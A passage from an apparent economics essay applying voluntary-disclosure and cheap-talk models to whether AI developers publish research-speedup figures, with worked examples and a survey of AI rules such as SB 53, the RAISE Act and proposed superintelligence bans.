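For an entry cost *K* between 10 and 40, full disclosure is the only equilibrium when the prior is above (*K* − 10)/30. At *K* = 25 the cutoff is 50%. At *K* = 16 it falls to 20%, so an incumbent that was silent at a prior of 30% now reveals everything. At *K* = 34 it rises to 80%, and silence becomes possible even at a prior of 70%. Cheaper entry therefore widens the range of priors in which the incumbent has to disclose, as Darrough and Stoughton found. If entry costs more than 40, the rival never enters, so the incumbent has only investors to consider and the ordinary unraveling argument applies again.

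Looking back on the earlier paper, Darrough wrote that the threat of entry encourages voluntary disclosure, but conceded that the model gives deterrence "disproportionate importance". The accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia had objected that an entry game exaggerates how useful bad news is for discouraging entrants.

The result also depends on how much the incumbent knows about its rival. Suppose it knows only that the entry cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 50. The average is still 25, but news now changes the probability of entry gradually. If the incumbent discloses, it gets 68 in the high state and 46 in the low state. If it stays silent at a prior of 70%, the rival enters 62% of the time and the incumbent gets about 69.6 in the high state and 50.8 in the low state. The incumbent now prefers silence in both states, at the same prior that forced full disclosure before.

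Feltham and Xie (1992) reached a similar conclusion in a related model. Marra reports that full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium in that model when the incumbent needs little outside capital and its loss from entry varies. The need for capital matters in the example too. If the share price counts for two thirds of the payoff instead of half, an incumbent in the high state narrowly prefers to disclose (68 against 67.7). AI developers raise a lot of outside capital, which pushes them toward disclosure, but they also face several rivals whose costs they can only guess.

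### What counts as entry among AI developers

The frontier AI market already has several competitors, so the "entrant" responding to a speedup claim is usually a company that already sells similar models. It might put more staff and computing power into automating its own research, copy a method, or buy more compute. These options have very different entry costs. A developer that already runs thousands of coding agents can assign some of them to research at little extra cost, while a new data center takes years and a large loan. The same claim could therefore settle whether a rival builds a data center but have no effect on whether it assigns agents to research.

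Rivals also already have a strong belief about whether AI speeds up research, because they use it in their own work and can see whether it helps. If a rival already thinks automation is 90% likely to work, the expected return in the example is 37, and proof raises it only to 40, so the rival would have invested either way. When rivals are already this confident, a public speedup figure probably does much less damage than it would have when most developers doubted that AI could speed up research at all.

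The model's more surprising prediction, that a firm with bad news should publish it to deter rivals, fits AI developers poorly. The clearest bad news about AI tools, METR's 2025 finding that they slowed experienced programmers down, came from an evaluator with no rivals to deter. The poor fit may be partly because such news is hard to prove. A developer can show that a particular AI model did not speed up its staff, but it cannot easily show that it has nothing better in-house. The assumption that disclosures are truthful and checkable then fails for firms with bad news, the ones predicted to disclose first.

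### Whether automation works, and who is ahead

Smith suggests that what matters most may be whether good news for the firm is also good news for its competitors. If a disclosure shows that demand for everyone's product is high, rivals expand and the firm pays a proprietary cost. If it shows that the firm has made progress its rivals have not, the rivals may produce less. Disclosure then helps the firm with both investors and rivals, so the firm has no reason to hide good news.

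"AI has doubled our rate of progress" contains both kinds of news. It implies that automated research works, which any developer could exploit, and that one developer is already exploiting it. Suppose that in the high state the incumbent may also have a lead so large that an entrant would earn only 15 instead of 40. An incumbent that can prove such a lead keeps the rival out and earns 100, while one that can prove only that automation works earns 60. If a claim convinces the rival that automation works but leaves it unsure about the lead, the claim attracts entry unless the rival thinks the lead is at least 60% likely.

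*Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor* (Orhun, 2011) analyzes an incumbent that knows its own costs and the state of demand, which affects everyone. An entrant is most eager when demand is high and the incumbent is inefficient. Every other type of incumbent therefore discloses, so that the entrant doesn't mistake it for an inefficient incumbent in a high-demand market. If speedup claims worked the same way, a rival would take a company's silence to mean that automation works and that the company has no lead.

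Debt weakens this conclusion. When the incumbent has to borrow and might default, Orhun finds another equilibrium in which two types of incumbent both stay silent. Both have high costs. The one with high demand wants to mislead the entrant, while the one with low demand hopes lenders will mistake it for the other and charge it less interest.

A lead can also deter rivals in other settings. *Bidder Disclosure and Entry Deterrence in Second-Price Auctions*, by Botelho and Shalders, models an auction in which the established bidder commits to reporting whether its valuation is above a threshold. A potential competitor stays out after a high report and enters after a low one. Microsoft's critics have long accused it of announcing products early to deter competitors. Jansen (2005), in *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, notes that the judge in the 1994–95 licensing case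 against Microsoft recognized that such announcements might harm competition but did not restrict them.

In these models, a discouraged rival produces less or stays out of the market. A developer that believes the winner of an AI race will take most of the market might instead spend more when it learns that a rival is ahead, at least while it thinks it can catch up. Deterrence therefore seems more likely to work on small developers and new entrants than on the two or three companies closest behind.

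### The figure and the method

Disclosing a speedup figure carries different proprietary costs from disclosing the method behind it. In Jansen's model, one firm may have found a cheaper production process and its rival hasn't. If the innovator discloses its low cost, the rival learns that it faces an efficient competitor and produces less. But the rival also picks up some of the innovator's knowledge, which lowers its own cost and leads it to produce more.

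The model assumes that price falls by one for each additional unit of total output. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, the old unit cost is 40, the new one is 10, and the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the innovation succeeded. A share *κ* of the cost saving leaks to the rival.

| Innovator with the low cost | Its output | Rival's output | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses, *κ* = 0 | 40 | 10 | 1,600 |
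| Discloses, *κ* = 0.25 | 37.5 | 15 | 1,406 |
| Discloses, *κ* = 0.5 | 35 | 20 | 1,225 |
| Discloses, *κ* = 1 | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Stays silent, rival still thinks success 50% likely | 37.5 | 15 | 1,406 |

If less than a quarter of the saving leaks, the innovator gains by disclosing. If more than half leaks, it prefers silence even when the rival takes silence as proof that the innovation failed, because the innovator would still earn a profit of 1,225. Between a quarter and a half, successful innovators do whatever the rival expects, whether that is disclosing or staying silent.

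A speedup figure on its own has a low *κ*. A rival can learn from it that faster research is possible, and perhaps that looking for the cause would be worthwhile, but not the training recipe or the agent setup. The method has a high *κ*, especially when it consists of software and know-how that a competent team could reproduce in weeks. In Jansen's model the innovation is indivisible, so the firm has to disclose all of it or none. AI developers can publish the number and keep the method secret, which lets them discourage rivals without teaching them much.

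Jansen quotes the economist Robert Gertner's observation that "disclosure is unlikely" if a firm can prove its low costs only by revealing secrets that a competitor could use. A bare speedup figure is not very convincing because readers can't verify it, and each detail that makes it more convincing also raises *κ*. An outside evaluator eases this problem by checking the details in private and publishing only a conclusion. Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment follow this pattern.

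Smith also argues that a constant cost poorly describes the effect of disclosing a figure that changes how much rivals produce, because the harm depends on the figure and on how rivals respond. A constant may be good enough for technical details that simply help a competitor's development. In the payoff formula, publishing the method subtracts a roughly fixed amount, while publishing the figure changes *x* in *R*(*x*) and could even reduce the loss.

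### Competition in quantities or prices

Darrough showed that when companies already compete, their incentive to disclose depends on how they compete and what the news is about. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, while in Bertrand competition they choose prices. The table shows the disclosure policy that each of two firms would commit to before learning its news.

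| News | Firms choose quantities (Cournot) | Firms choose prices (Bertrand) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand shared by both firms | Silence, because news of high demand makes the rival produce more | Disclosure, because news of high demand makes the rival raise its price |
| The firm's own cost | Disclosure, because news of a low cost makes the rival produce less | Silence, because news of a low cost makes the rival cut its price |

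AI developers compete on both capacity and price. They order chips and data centers years ahead, and Smith notes that Cournot models suit production that firms can't adjust quickly. But developers can also change the price of access to a model overnight. The same announcement of cheaper research could lead one rival to scale back an expansion and another to cut prices, so the sign of *R* is uncertain even when the news concerns only one firm.

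Firms find it harder to keep a policy of silence once they know their news, because rivals draw conclusions from the silence. Darrough finds that firms then disclose nearly all demand news under Cournot competition, but seldom disclose cost news under Bertrand competition if their products are close substitutes. Smith is skeptical of the first result. Later work found that Cournot firms would withhold extreme values of demand, but that result holds only if firms can produce negative quantities.

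Darrough also shows that a disclosure rule could sometimes help the firms it binds. Two Cournot competitors would each stay silent about demand, yet they and their customers might be better off if a regulator made both firms disclose. Smith explains that this works when the products are different enough, because each firm then gains more from its competitor's information than it loses by revealing its own. Leading AI models are probably too similar for that. In Cheynel and Ziv's *On Market Concentration and Disclosure* (2020), proprietary costs rise with the number of competitors and with how easily customers can switch between products. More competition within the market therefore favors silence, although easier entry favors disclosure in the entry game.

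### A duopoly in the laboratory

*Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 1998) tested whether people disclose differently when the news concerns the whole industry. Each of its two experiments had six sessions of eight students. Half the students played managers and half played opponents, and they were paired anew in each of 16 periods. The two players in a pair competed by choosing how much to produce, and the price was 20 minus their total output.

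Each unit cost 2, 4 or 6 francs (the experiment's currency) to produce, with equal probability. The manager had a 100%, 90% or 70% chance of learning the cost, depending on the session, and could reveal it truthfully or send a question mark. The opponent then chose how much to produce. The cost applied to both players in the first experiment but only to the manager in the second, where both players knew the opponent's cost.

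Theory predicts that managers who are certain to know the cost always disclose it. When they might not know it, they should hide costs that would encourage a rival, namely a low industry-wide cost or a high cost of their own.

The first experiment partly confirmed this. Managers disclosed high industry-wide costs more often than low ones. Compared with no disclosure, opponents produced less when told the cost was 6 and more when told it was 2. But managers who were certain to know the cost disclosed it less often than those who might not have known it, the opposite of what unraveling implies.

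In the second experiment, neither the level of the cost nor the chance that the manager knew it significantly affected disclosure, and opponents did not change their output in response. A likely explanation for the contrast with the first experiment is that opponents can learn about their own costs from industry-wide news, whereas news about the manager matters only if they think through what the manager will do next. Small stakes do not explain the contrast, because by the standard formula for this market, a disclosed cost two francs higher should change the opponent's output by two thirds of a unit in both experiments, downward in the first and upward in the second.

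This suggests that rivals will respond more reliably to a speedup claim as evidence that automated research works than as evidence that the developer is ahead. If so, a developer that publishes a high figure to intimidate its competitors may mostly encourage them. The evidence is limited, since the subjects were students and no investors took part. Executives at competing developers have much more reason than students to think a step ahead.

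A later experiment supports the result for shared news. Jansen and Pollak (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, ran seven versions of a similar game. As theory predicts, subjects who competed in quantities revealed low demand more often than high demand, and subjects who competed in prices did the reverse. The pattern held whether one or both firms could disclose and whether their products were identical or similar.

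### Where the models fit poorly

In the entry game the incumbent speaks only once, whereas a developer releases new models, safety reports and interviews every few weeks, so each statement also affects how audiences interpret the next. After publishing one speedup figure, a developer can hardly claim later that it can't measure its speed. Smith cites a model by Einhorn and Ziv in which a firm that has information in one period is likely to have it in the next, so disclosure tends to persist. Firms may also publish bad news to build a reputation for openness. Once a competitor has committed to a large automated research program, the first developer has little left to deter and can talk more freely.

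Rivals may also find out through leaks or from researchers they hire. When the prior is 30% and the rival, but not investors, may learn the truth, an incumbent in the high state still does better by staying silent if the probability that the rival learns is below about 87%. If the rival is certain to find out, silence is worth 56.5 and disclosure 60, so the incumbent tells investors what the rival already knows. Secrecy is therefore worth less to a developer whose staff often move to rivals. But because silence can be the better choice even when a leak is likely, investors and the public may be the last to learn about an acceleration that is well known in the industry.

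Model releases reveal some of the same information. A competitor can test each new model, compare its release date and scores with those of earlier models, and estimate the pace of progress. These estimates leave out unreleased models, so a company that keeps its best models in-house can hide an acceleration for longer than one that releases everything it trains.

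## When a regulator acts above a threshold

A developer might face no new duties if officials believe its speedup is 1.9, and expensive ones if they believe it is 2.1. *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) models a firm in this position. Investors pay more for the firm when the news is good, but an opponent takes a costly action once its estimate of the firm passes a threshold. The usual example of the opponent is a competitor, but the model also fits a regulator that acts above a threshold.

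### The model

*Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates the model in a simple form. As in the entry game, a firm either proves its value or stays silent, and investors and the opponent draw the same conclusion. The opponent acts if its estimate of the firm's value is at or above the trigger, and the action costs the firm a fixed amount.

Suppose a developer's true speedup is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3, and investors value the developer at the speedup they believe. A regulator acts if the expected speedup is at least 2, and its action costs the developer 0.8. A developer that proves a speedup of 1.99 therefore gets 1.99, while one that proves 2 gets only 1.2. Above the threshold, a developer must prove a speedup of about 2.8 to do as well as one just below it.

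Full disclosure is still an equilibrium. If audiences take silence to mean a speedup of 1, a silent developer gets 1, and every developer can get at least that much by disclosing. Audiences can hold this belief because no developer is silent in this equilibrium, so they never see evidence against it. If the penalty is above 1, a developer exactly at the trigger of 2 would be worth less than the slowest developer, so full disclosure would require audiences to assume that a silent developer is at 2.

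In Wagenhofer's model, developers never all stay silent in equilibrium. In the example, if they all did, audiences would expect the average figure, 2, and the regulator would act against everyone, leaving each developer with 1.2. A developer at 1.9 would do better by proving its figure. If the trigger were higher, at 2.3, the regulator would leave silent developers alone, but a developer at 2.2 would gain by disclosing because its figure is above average and still below the trigger.

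Between these extremes, some developers may disclose while others don't. Developers moderately above the trigger want to avoid the penalty, but if only they stayed silent, the regulator would infer that any silent developer was above the trigger. They need slow developers to stay silent too, which lowers the average speedup of the silent group. Slow developers also prefer silence, because investors overvalue them when they can't tell them from faster ones. The silent developers therefore fall into two separate ranges, one at the bottom of the scale and one just above the trigger.

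### Working out the silent ranges

Let *e* be the speedup audiences expect when a developer is silent. Suppose *e* is below 2, so the regulator doesn't act when the developer is silent.

1. A silent developer gets *e*. A developer below the trigger gets its true value by disclosing, so it stays silent if that value is below *e*.
2. A developer at or above the trigger gets its true value minus 0.8 by disclosing. It stays silent if its value is below *e* + 0.8.
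3. The silent developers are therefore those from 1 to *e* and those from 2 to *e* + 0.8.
4. For audiences to be right, the average of this group must equal *e*. The shortfalls of members below *e* must cancel the excesses of members above it.
5. The shortfalls add up to (*e* − 1)²/2 and the excesses to [0.8² − (2 − *e*)²]/2. Setting these equal gives (*e* − 1)² + (2 − *e*)² = 0.8².

The equation has two solutions, about 1.76 and 1.24. Together with full disclosure, the example therefore has three equilibria.

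| Equilibrium | Who stays silent | Share of developers above the trigger that avoid action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Nobody | 0% | 1.60 |
| *e* ≈ 1.24 | 1 to 1.24 and 2 to 2.04 | 4% | 1.61 |
| *e* ≈ 1.76 | 1 to 1.76 and 2 to 2.56 | 56% | 1.83 |

The equilibrium at 1.24 is unstable. If audiences guess slightly more than 1.24 for a silent developer, more fast developers stay silent, the silent group's average rises above the guess, and the guess rises toward 1.76. If audiences guess slightly less, the silent group shrinks until everyone discloses. The equilibrium at 1.76 is stable under small errors like these.

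Developers also have good reason to prefer this outcome to full disclosure. Every silent developer does better, and those that disclose do just as well. The regulator does much worse, because it acts against fewer than half of the developers it would want to act against. About two thirds of all developers say nothing, and more than 40% of those are above the trigger.

This outcome requires a penalty of at least about 0.71 (the square root of one half) but less than 1. Below that range, the equation has no solution. Too few fast developers find hiding worthwhile, so the silent group is always slower than audiences assumed, and silence unravels. At 1 or more, so many fast developers want to hide that the silent group's average would reach 2 and the regulator would act on silence as well. A lower trigger needs a smaller penalty. With a trigger of 1.5, the range is about 0.35 to 0.5. Suijs notes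 that partial disclosure in Wagenhofer's model is possible but not frequent, which fits these narrow ranges.

A regulator that mainly wants information could therefore do better with a lighter penalty. With a penalty of 0.6, full disclosure is the only equilibrium, and the regulator learns about every developer above 2. The regulator could also announce that it will treat silence like a figure above the trigger. Developers could then no longer avoid the penalty by staying silent, so the ordinary unraveling argument would apply again. But this would also punish developers that really have no reliable estimate.

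### When proof itself costs money

In Wagenhofer's model, a firm can prove its value at no cost, but a developer that wants outsiders to believe its speedup figure has to give evaluators staff time and access, as Anthropic did for METR. Suijs adds a fixed cost of proof to the model and finds that even a small one rules out full disclosure.

In the example, adding a cost of 0.1 for proof merges the two silent ranges. Every developer below 2.8 now stays silent, and only the very fastest disclose. The silent group averages 1.9 and includes developers just under the trigger, who would get at most 1.9 after paying for proof. There is also a second equilibrium in which only developers below 1.2 stay silent.

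If the regulator then raised its trigger to 2.1 and the penalty to 0.9, developers might disclose nothing. Audiences would expect a silent developer's speedup to be 2, just under the new trigger, and no developer could gain by correcting them.

Suijs also finds an equilibrium in which only mediocre news is withheld. With the original trigger of 2, a proof cost of 0.1 and a penalty of at least 1.2, the only silent developers can be those between 2 and 2.2. Audiences can infer from their silence almost exactly where they stand, so the regulator acts against them anyway, and they save only the cost of proof. Slower developers pay for proof because it spares them the larger penalty. In the earlier cases, silent developers come from both ends of the scale, so a regulator can infer less from silence.

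### What published figures would look like

If the equilibrium at 1.76 described real developers, some published speedups would fall between 1.76 and the trigger at 2, and others would fall above 2.56, from developers fast enough to accept the penalty. None would fall between 2 and 2.56. This gap is the more reliable prediction, because it remains when proving a speedup has a small cost, while the cluster below the trigger disappears.

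In the model, developers cannot change their figures, so the cluster consists only of those whose true figures are just under the trigger. A real developer with honest estimates of 1.9 and 2.2 from different benchmarks could publish only the 1.9, and one at 2.04 could round down to "about 2" or change the baseline period. These choices would produce an excess of figures just below the trigger as well as a gap above it. An unusually large number of figures just under the trigger would therefore point to selective measurement rather than to silence alone.

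The record is still too small to test either version. Anthropic made its August statement when one indicator implied 1.97, a value at which the model predicts disclosure, although a developer in the model would have published the exact figure. In November Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold, a case in which the model predicts silence, but METR's estimate was already public by then.

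A good test needs several developers that measure speedup in the same way and face the same numerical trigger. The test would be even better if a regulator later changed the trigger. The gap should then move with the trigger if developers were staying silent to avoid it, but stay where it was if they merely found round numbers like 2 hard to confirm.

### An experiment with a fixed opponent

According to Ackert and colleagues, King and Wallin's 1995 laboratory experiment on disclosure included both investors and an opponent, whose behavior the researchers specified in advance. The results supported partial disclosure over full disclosure and agreed with Wagenhofer's predictions. This evidence is useful because the theory allows full disclosure whenever proof is free and doesn't by itself determine which equilibrium people will settle on.

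King and Wallin's earlier experiments, from 1990 and 1991, had investors but no opponent. A manager who owned an asset, and sometimes knew its value, decided what to disclose before investors bid for it. The results supported full disclosure when investors knew that the manager was informed and rules prohibited fraud, and partial disclosure when investors couldn't tell whether the manager was informed. This suggests that the opponent made the difference in 1995, although comparisons between separate experiments are less certain than those within one.

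Ackert and colleagues treated the fixed opponent as a limitation and used live opponents in their own study, with mixed results. Their criticism is fair when the opponent represents a competitor, since competitors think for themselves. A fixed opponent is a better model of a law that imposes duties automatically above a stated figure, but a poor model of officials who can decide whether to investigate, or of a legislature that hasn't yet decided whether to pass a law.

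### What current and proposed rules respond to

A speedup claim can trigger a rule only if the rule depends in some way on speedup, but the main existing laws depend mostly on size and on things going wrong.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 took effect this year. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027. It has similar compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

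The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The Code addresses research acceleration more directly than the American laws do, because it lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess risks. A high speedup could count as evidence in that assessment, but no particular speedup figure creates a new duty.

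These rules give the largest developers almost no extra reason to hide a speedup, because the same duties apply whether the public thinks research is going 1.2 or 3 times as fast. In the payoff formula, the rules add a constant to *G*, and a constant can't affect what a developer discloses. Triggers based on compute may become less relevant as research accelerates, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power.

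Bills in the US Congress are more ambitious. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced theirs on September 23, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems by capability. The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

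A speedup figure would be at most indirect evidence under this bill. An AI that makes researchers several times as productive may be close to human performance in one important field, but the bill's definition requires breadth. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban. If so, every leading developer is already above the trigger. The bill would then burden them heavily, but none could avoid it by publishing a lower speedup figure.

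Two other proposals target research automation itself. In November, according to Reason, Casar called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and described it as a priority for the next Congress. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties.

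These proposals come closest to Wagenhofer's trigger, but their effect depends on what counts as self-improvement. Lorica raises the same question about regulating AI developers. A ban on any use of AI in building the next model would cover all the leading developers, whatever their speed. A ban that applied only above some level of automation or acceleration would give developers near that level a strong reason to stay silent. Even if the law set no numerical threshold, prosecutors could cite a company's statement that AI had doubled its pace.

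*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. It also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. The waiting period responds to research automation, but it starts when a stronger model arrives, not when a developer publishes a speedup. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable.

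| Rule or proposal | Main trigger | Does a higher speedup figure matter? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Compute, revenue, incidents | Hardly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Compute, revenue, incidents | Hardly |
| EU Code of Practice | Compute; risk assessment includes automated AI R&D | As evidence |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Broad human-level capability, or ability to disempower humanity | As indirect evidence |
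| Casar's narrower ban | Recursive self-improvement | Probably, depending on the definition |
| Khanna's planned bill | Self-improving AI | Probably, depending on the definition |
| Amodei's waiting period | A much stronger model that could help build the next | Mainly as evidence of what the model can do |

The rules also differ greatly in how much they would burden a developer. In the worked example, the two silent ranges require a penalty of at least 0.71, or about 35% of the value of a developer at the trigger. Reporting duties are a far smaller burden, and a waiting period probably would be too. If a new model would speed up research by 20% compared with the previous one, a developer that waits 75 days gives up about 15 days of progress, and one that waits 14 days gives up less than 3. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,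 considers the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. Over the six further model generations that Häggström assumes, the waits would total only 84 days.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the company announced the waiting period and a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. One morning of trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected a large loss. Of the measures above, only a ban or a long pause seems expensive enough to produce the kind of silence Wagenhofer describes.

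### Whether regulators are opponents

Anthropic's prospectus contains the best direct evidence that disclosure can provoke regulators. In a passage Lansing quotes, Anthropic writes that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" as grounds for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. The statement that this has already happened is stronger evidence than a warning that it could, because companies list many possible risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. However, the passage gives no example and doesn't mention speedup figures.

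In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", which it links to its political engagement and public positions on AI safety. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the consequences Anthropic thinks could follow, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas. Anthropic nevertheless expects to continue its advocacy.

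Most of Anthropic's disputes with Washington have had little to do with the speed of its research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, traces the largest to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

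These disputes can be expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, while Anthropic was fighting an export control, the Department of War announced it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. But Anthropic would presumably have faced the military dispute whether its speedup was 1.2 or 2, so losses like this lower a developer's value without giving it a reason to hide its speedup. Such disputes could still affect disclosure indirectly, if officials who already dislike a company are quicker to use a high speedup figure against it.

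Federal policy also makes a penalty less certain. Bloomberg reported that President Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In the worked example, if the regulator has less than about an 88% chance of imposing its penalty of 0.8 after its estimate passes the trigger, the expected penalty falls below 0.71 and the two silent ranges disappear. If the chance is only 50%, the penalty must be between about 1.4 and 2 to bring them back. An unlikely ban can therefore have the same effect on disclosure as a smaller penalty that is almost certain.

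Governments may reward a high figure. In a 2025 statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and the administration both wanted America to secure its lead in AI. If a government gave contracts or lighter rules to developers with a speedup above 2, faster developers would gain from both investors and officials, and the usual unraveling argument would apply.

But a government that welcomes a national lead may also want to control it. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus, and export controls can prevent a company from selling its best models abroad. Officials might therefore welcome a speedup of 2 and start to restrict the company at 3. In that case, the fastest developers would have the most reason to hide their speedup, even from a friendly government.

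Some developers also want more regulation. In another passage that Lansing quotes, Anthropic tells investors that it has advocated industry-wide standards focused mainly on the use of AI to accelerate AI development, and that such rules could slow its own growth. A credible speedup figure supports the case for such standards. The company that published the figure would be at little disadvantage to its rivals if Congress responded with a law covering every leading developer, but it would carry the whole burden if regulators responded only by investigating it.

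Developers can also try to influence where the trigger is set. Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker. In October Politico reported that Anthropic was promoting its own bill in Congress, which Lansing says would let the government block a model's release if it posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A company could publish a very high speedup without coming near that trigger, but the same figure might bring it under a ban on recursive self-improvement.

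## When conflicting audiences make a claim believable

In the models so far, a developer can stay silent but cannot lie. Many real speedup claims are closer to cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that nobody can check at the time.

If such a claim has only one audience, that audience often has no reason to believe it. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9* gives the basic argument. Suppose investors pay more when they believe a developer's speedup is higher, and one statement would raise their estimate more than another. Every developer would make that statement, whatever its true speedup, so it would carry no information and investors should keep their earlier estimate. Regulators who impose duties on fast developers have the opposite problem, because every developer would tell them that its research is slow.

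Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out what changes when both audiences hear the same statement.

### The conditions for truthful talk

Applied to speedup claims, the model has a developer who knows whether the true state is a high or a low speedup, and two audiences, investors and regulators, who each want to match their action to that state. The key quantity is the developer's gain when an audience believes the truth rather than the opposite. This gain is *v* for investors and *w* for regulators, with a subscript H or L for the true state. A negative value means the developer would do better if that audience believed a lie.

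- Investors can believe a private statement if *v*_H and *v*_L are both at least zero.
- Regulators can believe a private statement if *w*_H and *w*_L are both at least zero.
- Both can believe a public statement if *v*_H + *w*_H and *v*_L + *w*_L are both at least zero.

In public, the developer has to tell both audiences the same thing, so its gains from telling each the truth are added together. If it has no reason to lie to either audience in private, it has no reason to lie in public. The total gain can also be positive when honesty with one audience would leave the developer worse off, so a public claim can be credible when a private one is not. Even when these conditions hold, truthful talk is only possible, not guaranteed, because there is always another equilibrium in which the audiences ignore whatever the developer says.

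### Why conflict alone is not enough

Suppose a developer gains 10 if investors think its speedup is high and loses 6 if regulators think so. By telling investors the truth rather than the opposite, the developer gains 10 when its speedup is high and loses 10 when it is low. By telling regulators the truth, it loses 6 when the speedup is high and gains 6 when the speedup is low.

The sums are +4 and −4. A slow developer still gains 4 by exaggerating, so it would make the same claim as a fast one, and neither audience can believe it. Investors and regulators give the developer opposing incentives, but this only reduces the gain from exaggerating from 10 to 4.

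Now suppose that a slow developer would lose 14 with regulators by falsely claiming a high speedup, while a fast developer still loses 6 by truthfully claiming one. Each developer then gains 4 overall by telling the truth, so the public claim is credible. Neither audience could have believed the claim in private, so this works only if the developer cannot brief them separately.

In this example, the loss from making a high claim has to be below 10 for a fast developer and above 10 for a slow one. Raising it to 14 for both would stop the slow developer from exaggerating, but the fast one would then want to look slow. The loss therefore has to be larger for the developer that exaggerates.

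The payoff formula Π(*x*) = *I*(*x*) − *R*(*x*) − *G*(*x*) cannot produce this result because it depends only on what audiences believe, not on the true speedup. Fast and slow developers would therefore all want audiences to hold the same belief. For unverified claims to be reliably informative, at least one of the three terms must also depend on the true speedup.

A claim could become believable if it can be checked later. *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure* (Stocken, 2000) models a manager who repeatedly makes unverifiable statements to an investor. In a single round, the manager communicates nothing. Over many rounds, the manager almost always tells the truth if the manager is patient, accounting reports are good enough to test past statements, and the investor judges the record over a long enough period. AI developers also make repeated claims, but no standard accounting report covers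 research speed, so an exaggeration may go unnoticed for years.

Regulation could also affect fast and slow developers differently. If developers that claim a large speedup must monitor their automated research, a company that already runs thousands of research agents probably needs most of that monitoring anyway. A slow developer would have to build it for little benefit. A mandatory pause, however, would hurt a fast developer more, because it loses more progress for each day it waits.

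### Discipline and subversion

Farrell and Gibbons call the credible version of this example "mutual discipline" because each audience gives the developer a reason to be honest with the other. They distinguish it from four other cases, shown here with illustrative numbers.

| Case | Gain from truth with investors (high, low) | Gain from truth with the other audience (high, low) | Sum (high, low) |
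|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 7, 7 |
| One-sided discipline | 5, 5 | −3, 3 | 2, 8 |
| Subversion | 5, 5 | −8, 8 | −3, 13 |
| Mutual discipline | 10, −10 | −6, 14 | 4, 4 |
| No communication | 10, −10 | −6, 6 | 4, −4 |

Farrell and Gibbons illustrate one-sided discipline and subversion with a firm that can talk honestly to investors but would always tell a potential rival to stay away. If the firm cares more about investors, their presence disciplines it, and the rival can learn from its public statements. If it cares more about the rival, the rival's presence subverts the firm's communication with investors, who can no longer trust those statements.

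The boundaries between these cases are clear partly because there are only two states. Farrell and Gibbons note that with three, a public statement may reveal one state without distinguishing between the other two. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found cases with three types of sender in which the sender can convey information privately but no public statement is credible. In a laboratory experiment, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that senders conveyed more information when a truthful equilibrium existed, and that adding a second audience changed communication between the sender and the first.

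### When the developer would rather stay silent

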